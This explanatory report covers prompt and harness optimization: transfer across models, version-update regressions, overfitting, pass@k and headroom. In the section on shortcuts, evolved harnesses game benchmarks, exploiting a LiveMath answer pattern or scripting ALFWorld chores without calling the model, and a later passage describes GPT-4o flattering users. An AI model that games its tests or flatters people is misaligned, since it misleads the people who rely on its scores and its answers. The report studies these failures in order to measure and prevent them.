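In the single-problem rows, tuning on problem 25 raised the training score but left the prompt worse than the untuned one on all four contests. Two problems were apparently enough to rule out tricks that work on only one, while still giving a clear signal. The winning prompt asked the model to think aloud at length, including its doubts and dead ends, which can help with any hard problem. GEPA's prompt contained advice about line segments of fixed length between two axes, a case patch that didn't help on the later contests.

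Choosing the two problems also takes a lot of computation, because many prompts must first be compared on all 30 problems. Gao and colleagues' analysis used 16 prompts and generated 128 answers per prompt for each problem, or 61,440 answers in total. With a smaller model, tuning on the best pair raised scores by only one or two points on three contests and lowered the score by half a point on the fourth. On IFBench, where the same prompt tends to help with most instructions, tuning on smaller slices gave worse results.

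| IFBench examples used for tuning | Gain on those examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 points | 39.5% |
| 16 | 18 points | 37.4% |
| 4 | 25 points | 35.7% |
| 1 | 38 points | 35.4% |

The untouched model scored 35.0%, so the largest gain in tuning went with almost no gain in testing.

Scores also fell sharply on HMMT 2026, but the same prompt still came out best. Every prompt scored roughly 20 points or more below its AIME 2025 result, and the best prompt's lead over the untouched model shrank from 7.0 points to 1.5.

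### The same prompt on another model

Operators often change models, to save money or because a better one appears, and then have to decide whether to keep the prompt. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for eight models with six optimizers and tested them on 559 chess puzzles. They also gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the new model's untuned prompt, 16 did worse and two did equally well.

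A prompt's gain on its own model poorly predicted whether it would help other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite benefited most from tuning, but its prompt, which consisted mostly of worked examples, made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that only chooses from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimizer working directly on DeepSeek averaged 16.3%. Some of these effects are tiny, though, and the smallest gain from Jev's prompt, 0.18 points, is a difference of one puzzle.

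Lesort and colleagues also tested three of the tuned models on a different task, playing up to ten moves against a strong chess program from ten starting positions. Average move quality did not improve significantly, although two of the models were checkmated less often. Even on the puzzles, the gains were mostly on the easier ones. On the long, hard puzzles, the models found more of the solution's moves but rarely all of them.

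Other recent experiments show similarly mixed results. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes a search through about 100 candidate prompts per model for correcting grammar. The resulting prompts often worked on other models too. But the small model Qwen3-8B, which scored 50.7 before tuning and 52.3 with its own prompt, fell to 23.6 with the prompt tuned for Gemini because it missed far more errors. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), by contrast, a prompt tuned for Flash, a cheaper model, raised the score of Pro, a stronger model from the same family, from 72.5% to 80% on a bracket-matching task. Flash reached 91% with the same prompt, so Pro probably needed different instructions to reach its best score.

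How a prompt is tuned can matter more than which model it is tuned on. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) introduces an optimizer for models that read images. When used on Qwen3.5-4B, the prompts it tuned on three other models beat a TextGrad prompt tuned directly on Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. The prompt the new optimizer tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself scored about two points higher still.

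Transfer also depends on which part of the prompt the optimizer changed. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on a Qwen model to separate tangled conversations in a group chat, then tested them on a Gemma model. The rewritten task instructions mostly still helped, but the rewritten chat layouts usually did worse than the original layout. Very short prompts can also be fragile. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), an example prompt cut down for one Qwen model worked on none of five other models, while one cut down for a Gemma model worked on all five. Trimming for one model can evidently remove words that another model needs.

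There is some evidence on why this happens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the input of eleven models answering yes-or-no questions and recorded how each deletion shifted the answer. The typical squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for their answers but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Models that agree on the answer may therefore depend on different sentences, and a phrase that strongly affects one model's answer may have little effect on another's. This explanation probably also applies to Fu and colleagues' test, where part of the damage seemed to come from the change of model.

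A newer version of the same model can be better overall and still fail on inputs the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each of these inputs a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) gives an example from grading search results. Under one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 but had a negative flip rate of 5.7%. Under a second prompt, the rates were much higher for nearly every family of models, so the prompt's wording affects how many correct answers are lost in an upgrade.

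If the shop's assistant handles 800 of 1,000 tickets correctly, a rate of 5.7% means about 46 new mistakes. If the new model also fixes 96 old ones, accuracy would rise from 80% to 85%, and the developer might never notice that the assistant now fails on a kind of ticket it used to handle.

### Prompts that outlive their model

Instructions that compensated for an old model's weaknesses can limit a new one. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports that it removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations." One deleted rule was to write no comments in code by default. Older models' comments were often wrong, so the rule was worth having even though some users and some complicated code needed comments. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction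 to follow the style of the surrounding code.

An average score on coding tasks is a weak test for some of these deletions. Anthropic had written strong rules partly to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 sessions would hardly affect the average.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove instructions to double-check answers, because the model already checks its work and the instructions make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar problem with tools. Earlier models used tools too rarely, so developers wrote in capitals that the model MUST use them, but the same wording can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. OpenAI likewise recommends cutting detailed step-by-step guidance for GPT-5.5 unless the product requires a particular procedure.

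Newer models sometimes need more instruction, though. Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models, so a prompt that never mentioned length may now need an instruction to be brief. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which suggests that old prompts are more often wasteful than badly broken.

A small experiment supports that view. Huxiu's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk by Anthropic's Lance Martin, describes a test on about 50 synthetic customer-support tickets. Martin added outdated instructions to the prompt, such as demands for repeated checking, and switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. Performance rose slightly and costs fell. Removing the instructions with an automatic audit improved both further. Because Martin planted the instructions, the test can't show how much a typical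 prompt would gain from such an audit. But a developer who looked only at the score after the switch would have seen an improvement and kept the outdated instructions.

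## What happens in agents and operators' deployments

The shop scores the assistant on one decision per refund ticket. In use, the assistant also holds conversations, looks up orders, changes records and must follow company policies that the 50 tickets never involved. A rule that improves the one decision can make the assistant worse at any of these other tasks.

### A refund rule in a wholesale dispute

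Suppose tuning has added a rule to the shop's prompt to always offer a refund code if the shop made a mistake. The code lets customers claim their money back without waiting for an employee. The rule raises the slice score because the old prompt often produced only an apology, and every customer in the 50 tickets had already paid.

Then a café that buys on credit writes in. It ordered 400 mugs at $6 each, 40 never arrived, and the $2,400 invoice is due in two weeks. The shop's policy for business customers is to correct the invoice, but the assistant follows its rule and sends a $240 refund code for mugs the café hasn't paid for. The order system then marks the complaint as settled. When the café's buyer asks for a corrected invoice, the assistant looks up the order, sees a settled complaint and refuses. The buyer replies that a sales representative promised to cancel the whole invoice, and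 the prompt has no instructions for that case.

The dispute is outside the task the shop tuned the prompt for, and a different policy applies to it. It also runs over several turns, involves tools that change records, and includes a customer who pushes back. The refusal would have been reasonable if the record had been right, so the second mistake follows from the first.

When errors carry forward, a small drop in accuracy per step can cause a large drop in completed tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, it completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of tasks. A prompt change that lowers accuracy to 98% per step reduces this to 67%. Customers would see a loss of 15 percentage points, though a test of single steps would show a loss of only one. Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the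 real loss would usually be smaller.

Some benchmarks reproduce these conditions. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for a retailer, an airline or a telecom company. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools, and another model plays a customer whose requests change during the conversation. The agent passes only if the company's database ends up in exactly the right state, so the café's refund code would count as a failure even if the conversation was polite.

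*XYEval* (2026) modified the τ²-bench customers to push misleading suggestions. The table gives success rates in percent, first with ordinary customers and then with misleading ones.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 84.0 → 44.0 | 86.0 → 64.0 | 90.0 → 52.0 |
| Retail | 85.1 → 58.8 | 88.6 → 79.0 | 89.5 → 78.1 |
| Telecom | 97.4 → 94.7 | 93.0 → 94.7 | 87.7 → 76.3 |

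An operator who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with misleading customers only on telecom tasks would conclude that they hardly affect it, but it loses 40 points on airline tasks. GPT-5.5 has the best airline score with ordinary customers, but Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 12 points with misleading ones. These results compare models rather than prompts, so they don't show how often misleading customers change which prompt is best. They do show that an agent's score with cooperative customers can poorly predict its score with difficult ones.

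### Shortcuts on the tuning tasks

Developers can tune an agent's whole harness with the same loop they use for prompts, a practice researchers call harness evolution. In Meta-Harness, one of the best-known methods, a coding agent reads earlier versions of the harness, their scores and transcripts of their runs, then writes new versions. The coding agent can write code as well as instructions, so a case patch can replace the model's work entirely with code.

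Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an extreme example in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Meta-Harness expanded a small Qwen model's harness from 66 lines of code to 503, and the new harness completed every tuning task without calling the model. Its code listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and had a fixed procedure for each chore.

LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, contained another shortcut. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option making this claim was the right answer all 21 times. Three harness-evolution methods independently found this pattern. One wrote code to detect the option, another made it the default choice, and the third added an instruction to select it without solving the problem.

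To find out how much of a gain comes from such shortcuts, Ding and colleagues split it into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

The researchers measure overfitting by disabling the shortcuts they can find and seeing how far the score falls. They measure the effect of extra computation by letting the original harness use as many model calls as the new one and seeing how far its score rises. The rest of the new harness's gain is an upper limit on the improvement that could carry over to other tasks. In the 21 experiments where the gain on the tuning tasks was statistically significant, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

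Overfitting explained nearly all of Meta-Harness's gains on ALFWorld but little or none of its gains on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. In two of the SWE-bench experiments, however, the whole gain fell into the remainder, and the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Selection optimism could explain this, since the formula has no separate term for luck.

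These problems cast doubt on any gain that a study measures on its own tuning tasks. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three earlier studies, including the one that introduced Meta-Harness, reported final results on the benchmark tasks that had guided the search. When Ding and colleagues used held-out tasks instead, the gain was smaller in 13 of 15 experiments outside ALFWorld. In eight it was less than half as large, and in four the new harness did worse than the original.

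Testing on held-out tasks can fail to reveal a shortcut if those tasks contain the same flaw. LiveMath's test questions also include the suspicious option. With its evolved harness, the smallest Qwen model correctly answered all 53 questions that had the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing the harness by its score on validation tasks was also unreliable, raising the held-out score in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness experiments and lowering it in the other six.

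### From the same benchmark to unrelated tasks

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. They used 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. The starting harness was minimal, with a single tool for running commands. The table gives success rates in percent on the 34 test tasks, averaged over two runs.

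| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |

Each of the two changes amounts to about one success in 68 attempts, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of several points. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to severe overfitting. But when they evolved and tested harnesses on all 89 tasks, the average single-attempt gain was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. They also suggest that a basic harness may be enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve.

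Harness evolution did much better on games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out each game's goal by playing, harness evolution raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5. The harness adapted to each game separately during play, so the experiment shows that specialising can help a lot with the task at hand, but it doesn't test whether the changes transfer.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested one harness on its tuning tasks and then on increasingly different ones. In each task, an agent spends hours improving a piece of software or a model and is scored from 0 to 1, with an expert's solution as a reference. An optimizer revised the harness over four rounds, based on how the model LongCat-2.0 worked on three randomly chosen system optimization tasks. The researchers then froze the harness and used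 it on the other tasks.

| Where the harness was used | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three tuning tasks | +0.12 |
| Other system-optimization tasks | +0.06 |
| System-optimization tasks with GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated families of tasks | No clear gain |

The new instructions told the agent to work out what the grader rewards, to attempt a larger change when progress stalls, and to protect the best version found so far. The gain halved on related tasks and disappeared on unrelated ones, even though none of the instructions was a fix for a specific case and all three sound useful for almost any task. A developer therefore can't judge how widely a rule will help just by reading it.

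In the same study, models wrote down lessons from one solved task and applied them to others. This backfired for Claude Opus 4.7, which had learned to save time by storing earlier answers. It spent six rounds trying this on a task whose inputs rarely repeated, and only made the program slower. Other models benefited from their lessons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average rose by 0.093, mostly because its notes on checking constraints and undoing mistakes helped it avoid failing tasks outright.

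### Repairs and new failures

A change to a prompt or harness usually fixes some tasks and breaks others. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express the overall effect with a short formula. Let p be the original harness's success rate, r the share of its failures that the new one fixes, and q the share of its successes that the new one breaks:

change in success rate = (1 − p) × r − p × q

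A new prompt raises the success rate only if q is less than r × (1 − p)/p, where p is the current success rate, q is the share of successes the prompt breaks, and r is the share of failures it fixes. If the shop's assistant already handles 80% of cases, the prompt has to break successes at less than a quarter of the rate at which it fixes failures. At 95%, the limit is one nineteenth. A careless rule can do more harm to an assistant that already works well, because there are more successes to break.

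Xia and colleagues tested this on harnesses for software work. They ran an agent three times on each of 100 tasks, then had a model compare successful and failed runs of the same task and write rules to prevent the failures. Each rule has a trigger, which determines when it applies, and advice on what to check. One early rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model found a run where the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the rule now covers only failures that the agent's change caused.

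TransHarness then filters the rules by replaying them on transcripts from other tasks. It rejects rules that would apply almost everywhere or that would apply to successful runs more often than to failed ones. It separately checks for advice that depends on the solution to the original task.

Xia and colleagues compared four methods, giving each the same transcripts, model and starting harness. To reduce overfitting, one of the methods, *RRSI* (2026), restricts how the search proposes and selects changes. They tested all four on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 software tasks that none of the methods had used for tuning.

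| Method | Success rate | Gained from repairs | Lost to new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2% | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 points | 16.8 points |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 points | 13.0 points |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5 points | 11.2 points |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 points | 9.7 points |

All four methods fixed about the same number of failures but differed in how many successes they broke. Meta-Harness fixed 47% of the failures but broke 23% of the successes, above the formula's limit of 17%. Some of these fixes and breaks would also occur if the same harness ran twice, because an agent's results vary from run to run. That variation adds about equally to fixes and breaks, so it largely cancels out in the success rate.

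The success rate also depended on the number of tuning tasks. Rules from 25 and 50 tasks lowered it by 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively, while rules from 75 and 100 tasks raised it by 1.2 and 3.2 points. With all 100 tasks, TransHarness improved results by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and test benchmark that Xia and colleagues tried.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gains on tasks from new sources. On SWE-Bench Pro, the method learned from bugs in one software project and used two others to choose the best harness. That harness raised the success rate on three more projects from 37.3% to 46.9%. The success rate also rose from 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2, which simulates people's smartphones, and from 40% to 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The GAIA2 harness improved the score of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 5.6 points. The main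 results come from one tuning run per benchmark. A second run on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, still well above the starting harness's 53.0%.

AutoSaddler checks each promising change on separate development tasks and records what it fixed and what it broke. Without these checks, the GAIA2 score fell to 50.6%, below the starting harness's score. The unchecked version repaired about as many failures but caused more new ones. In one round, it added a tool for sending users progress reports and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary messaging tool. The share of previously successful development tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. The shop's refund rule has the same fault as the forced tool, because it applies every time the shop makes a mistake, whatever the customer needs.

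Edits to wording also did more damage than edits to code. Changes to prompts, tool descriptions and reminders fixed 58% of the failures they addressed and broke 17% of successes, while changes to tools and control code fixed 55% and broke 8%. One likely reason is that an instruction in the prompt can affect every decision the agent makes, while a repaired tool matters only when the agent uses it.

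Another approach is to store general rules separately from benchmark-specific ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) does this for agents that write secure software, and loads only the general rules on a new benchmark. Tuning on SecRepoBench raised the score on BaxBench from 42.9% to 57.1%, and tuning on BaxBench raised the score on SecRepoBench from 46.7% to 70.0%. Meta-Harness lowered the BaxBench score to 39.3% and the SecRepoBench score to 36.7%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 30 tasks. If so, Meta-Harness's loss on BaxBench was a single task.

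Meta-Harness does badly in several of these comparisons, but its developers didn't run any of them. Researchers who introduce a new method choose the benchmarks, adapt the older methods to them and usually have more practice with their own method. On AutoSaddler's three benchmarks, Meta-Harness changed the success rate by +0.2, −2.0 and +3.3 points, which looks more like no effect than consistent harm.

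A tuned harness can also make little difference on another benchmark. *Bad Genius* (2026) tuned a harness on OfficeQA and tested it on 150 FinanceBench questions with a different model. The average difference from the untuned harness was zero, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 3.1 points.

### One attempt or many

A harness can raise the average success rate while reducing the number of tasks an agent is able to solve at all. Researchers measure the second quantity with pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

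pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the shop's assistant handles a ticket correctly in 3 of 10 runs, its pass@2 on that ticket is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

Which of two prompts scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per task, when one success is enough. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one prompt always solves 60 and never solves the rest. Another solves each of 90 tasks half the time and never solves the other 10. The first prompt scores higher with one attempt, 60% to 45%, but the second scores higher with five, 87% to 60%.

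Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, found such reversals in real harnesses. They used Meta-Harness to tune one harness for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on three tasks. One was LawBench, in which the model predicts criminal charges. Tuning raised pass@1 on LawBench from 19% to 44%, but raised pass@64 only from 53% to 56%. It mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already solve sometimes.

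They then moved the harness to three new classification tasks and supplied labelled examples from each. On FiNER (financial labelling) and GoEmotions (emotions in text), it did slightly better than the original harness with one attempt but worse with two or more. On Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages), it did worse even with one attempt. With 64 attempts, it trailed by 6, 8 and 11 points on the three tasks.

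At least part of the trouble on Banking77 comes from the harness's code, which chooses a prompt template based on the number and average length of the possible labels. LawBench gets a template that allows several labels per answer, which suits it because a case can involve several charges. Banking77 gets the same template because it also has many short labels, but each of its messages has exactly one correct label. When a customer mentioned needing a new card and living in the United States, the model gave one label for ordering a card and another for supported countries, and only the second was correct.

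Pass@64 matters to operators who can use more than one attempt. A coding agent, for example, can try several solutions and keep one that passes its tests. Wang and colleagues found that this approach beat harness evolution on Terminal-Bench. Averaged over three models, five attempts with the starting harness solved 82.0% of tasks when automatic tests picked out a successful attempt. After five rounds of evolution, the selected harness solved 69.7% in one attempt, and 79.0% of tasks were solved in at least one of the five rounds. Much of the apparent progress during evolution therefore came from having five tries.

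The shop's assistant can't work this way with live customers, because it can't discard an attempt after sending the café a refund code. The shop should care most about pass@1, and a harness that makes its assistant more reliable is valuable even if it doesn't help the assistant solve new kinds of ticket.

### From one customer-service domain to another

An operator with a good prompt for retail customers may want to use it for telecom customers too. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) tested something close to this on τ²-bench with the Qwen2.5 models. A playbook is a file of written advice that a developer adds to an agent's prompt. The researchers tried each of nine playbooks, unchanged, in the domain it came from and in the two others.

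On average, a playbook did 1.72 points better in its own domain than in other domains, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 2.97. Prompt length can't explain the difference, because the text was the same in every domain. But the effect is small, and the comparison doesn't show how a playbook does against having none. Within the Qwen family, only one individual combination had an effect that survived correction for the number of tests. When playbooks moved between model families, two of the surviving effects were harmful. The evidence supports tuning in the right domain, but it doesn't show that a playbook usually helps even there.

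Tuning can also go wrong within one domain. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a run on τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-bench, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% on telecom tasks after four rounds. By the seventh round, after six consecutive edits of the same type, its score had fallen to 80.7%. It recovered to 99.1% by the ninth. An operator who released each version as soon as it was ready would have given customers the seventh-round version.

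### Prompt changes that passed internal tests

There are few well-documented public cases of a prompt change that passed an operator's tests and then did harm. The clearest is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers problems with its coding agent in March and April 2026. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

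Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, found no decline on its chosen evaluations and released it on April 16. While investigating user complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The case fits the pattern of a prompt that looks safe on one set of tests and fails on another. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, but it published no separate measurement of the effect on live users. Many complaints came before the instruction was added. Two other changes, a lower default for how long the model thinks and a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, had caused trouble in March and early April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each supported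 model for every prompt change, and it plans to gradually release changes that might reduce the quality of the model's work.

A better-known case from 2025 is harder to attribute to a prompt. After an update, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users and agreeing with almost anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and OpenAI's first fix was to change it. But OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* attributes the problem mainly to changes in training, including greater use of feedback from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The system message may have made the flattery worse, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

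Before the full release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Testing on people therefore has the same weakness as testing on tickets if the people are unusual or the measure rewards the wrong thing. The Claude Code team tries features on Anthropic employees first and releases only those the employees keep using, according to Willison's notes on a conversation with the team. These employees are likely to be more skilled with a coding agent than many customers, and they may accept short answers that would confuse a beginner.

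## From a high score to unwarranted confidence

Anthropic released its word limit, and OpenAI its flattering model, after test results that looked good. An operator that deploys a prompt because it scored best on the slice reasons the same way. Concluding from "it scored best" that "it is good enough to deploy" requires five premises, and it is easy to check one and assume the other four.

| Premise | What would justify it | Why people assume it |
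|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | Correct grading of enough fresh examples that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt | The tuning tool prints a number |
| The tuned prompt beats the untouched one | Scores for both prompts on the same fresh examples | Tuning is supposed to improve prompts, so nobody reruns the old one |
| The slice resembles deployment | A random sample of live inputs | The examples are real tickets |
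| The metric measures what the operator wants | Evidence that higher scores go with the results the operator cares about, such as fewer repeat complaints | The metric is easy to compute or explain |
| The model and its surroundings will stay the same | A fixed model version, and a new test after every change | The text of the prompt hasn't changed |

A confidence interval accounts for only part of one of the five kinds of error. Suppose the shop's winning prompt handles 45 of the 50 refund tickets correctly. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 82% to 98%. This calculation uses only the numbers 45 and 50, so the developer would get the same interval if the untouched prompt had handled 46 tickets, if all 50 came from one week in January, if the grader had passed polite replies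 that gave the wrong refund, or if the provider were about to retire the model.

The interval covers sampling error, the luck of which tickets ended up in the slice. It leaves out other errors, such as selection optimism, grading mistakes and leaked answers. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) let a prompt optimizer read its own test examples. Accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the examples. For the same number of examples, the interval around the inflated score would be narrower, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the accuracy p approaches 1.

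### Comparing the winner with the untouched prompt

An optimizer can return a prompt that is worse than the original even by the optimizer's own scores. Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer has GPT-5 rewrite a prompt up to three times and returns the rewrite with the highest validation accuracy. Once it has a usable rewrite, it can't return the original, even if the original scored higher. In 17 runs that returned a rewrite, the rewrite had lower validation accuracy than the original in two, the same in three, and higher in 12. Of those 12 rewrites, nine also did better than the original on the test set and three did worse.

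On average, the 17 rewrites gained 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 in testing, so validation was useful but not fully reliable. One rewrite for a privacy task gained 23 points in validation and 26 in testing. Another, for recognising hearsay, gained 12 points on 25 validation examples and lost 2 points on 49 test examples.

A high score can't replace this comparison, because a score of 90% may mean only that the tickets were easy. Scores depend far more on the questions than on the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, using systems where one model call passes its answer to another. For each of three tasks and two models, they ran 100 combinations of prompts on the same 30 questions. Question difficulty accounted for 19% to 91% of the variation in scores, while the separate effects of the two prompts accounted for at most 1.2%.

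Zhang and colleagues then tested whether tuning improves a prompt's score. Six optimizers, including APE and OPRO, each tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the chosen prompts on 100 held-out questions. They did this three times for each of four tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-tier model, for a total of 72 runs. In 49% of the runs, the tuned prompt scored lower than the untuned one, a plain prompt without worked examples. The table gives the scores, averaged over the three repeats.

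| Task | Required answer | Untouched | Average of six optimizers | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Structured ratings | 68.0 | 72.8 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | Free text | 82.4 | 82.2 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | Free text | 68.9 | 68.1 | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | Free text | 76.0 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

The comparison with a coin flip is misleading in two ways. First, it counts a loss of a tenth of a point the same as a loss of four points. Most of the differences on the three free-text tasks were small: even with 100 candidates, 17 of the 18 averages were within 1.3 points of the untouched prompt. Second, the 49% combines these tasks with HelpSteer2, where all six optimizers came out ahead. If every HelpSteer2 run beat the untouched prompt, then 35 of the other 54 runs, or 65%, fell below it.

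### When tuning helps

Zhang and colleagues call the successful case "can but doesn't". HelpSteer2 requires ratings against a rubric in JSON, a text format that software can read. Haiku can write JSON but answers in ordinary prose unless prompted otherwise. The three optimizers that scored above 74 all found the same structure. The other tasks accept ordinary prose, so Haiku's default format needed no correction.

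This explanation came after the results and depends on one successful task, but other work supports it. *APEX* (2026) describes an optimizer that raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy by 11.2 points, to 60.5%. Tuning helped most where the model already had the knowledge but the instructions didn't bring it out. Earlier, ESPO's large gain on grade-school mathematics came mainly from correcting the answer format.

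Whether optimizing a prompt helps depends on the model as well as the task. On Feedback-Bench, four of the six optimizers beat the untouched prompt with Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheaper model, but only one did with Haiku. On HelpSteer2, only one did with Nova Lite. In their chess experiments, Lesort and colleagues found that most of the eight models improved significantly with at least one of the six optimizers, but the best optimizer differed from model to model. However, they used a one-sided test at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, a model that no optimizer helped would still have about a 26% chance of showing at least one significant improvement.

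Zhang and colleagues propose a ten-minute check, costing about $5, for deciding whether to tune a prompt. The developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them on 20 held-out questions, and tunes only if the best one beats the original prompt by more than 2 points. They report that this rule separates their one success from their three failures.

The rule would not work for the shop, because each of its 20 tickets is worth 5 points and a single extra pass would satisfy the rule. Suppose 15 candidates are exactly as good as the untouched prompt and, as in the earlier example, any two prompts get different results on 16% of tickets. The best of the 15 would still lead the untouched prompt by about 11 points on average. The rule makes more sense when scores are finely graded, and so vary less by luck, or when there are many more tickets.

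### Strong models and three kinds of headroom

The better a model already is at a task, the less a prompt can improve its performance. Yang and Li tested this with qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, using what they call structured search, which divides a prompt into parts, such as the role, constraints, examples and output format, and tries different options for each. They started some searches from the original prompt and others from a version they had changed using rules meant to compensate for the model's known weaknesses.

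| Task | Untouched | Search from the untouched prompt | Search from the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.309 |
| Contract extraction | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.704 |
| Mathematics | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

Searching from the untouched prompt did not improve the score, and the other searches sometimes collapsed. Yang and Li count three collapses in five runs on financial analysis, but they list six scores. Three are between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other three are about 0.57, still below the untouched prompt's score. One of three runs on contracts fell to 0.17. GEPA and ESPO, which rewrite prompts freely, also made no significant difference on financial analysis with this model.

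The standard set-up in these experiments used only 5 examples to develop prompts, 8 to validate them and 20 to test them. Yang and Li treat differences of up to 0.01 as noise because repeated runs of the same prompt on the same day varied by 0.007. But that figure measures variation on the same 20 cases, not how much the result would change with 20 others. The collapses are too large to be due to the choice of cases, but the missing gains could be. A larger test, on 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, also found no gain. Five approaches scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a change.

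Yang and Li explain the results by dividing headroom, the room for improvement on a task, into three types.

- Knowledge headroom exists when the model lacks facts or abilities that the task needs. On very hard exam questions, where the untouched prompt got about 10% right, six approaches all ended up level.
- Physical headroom exists when the model runs out of space. With replies limited to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of the six approaches could raise it.
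- Protocol headroom exists when the model misreads the instructions or answers in the wrong format. This is the only type they think a prompt can fix.

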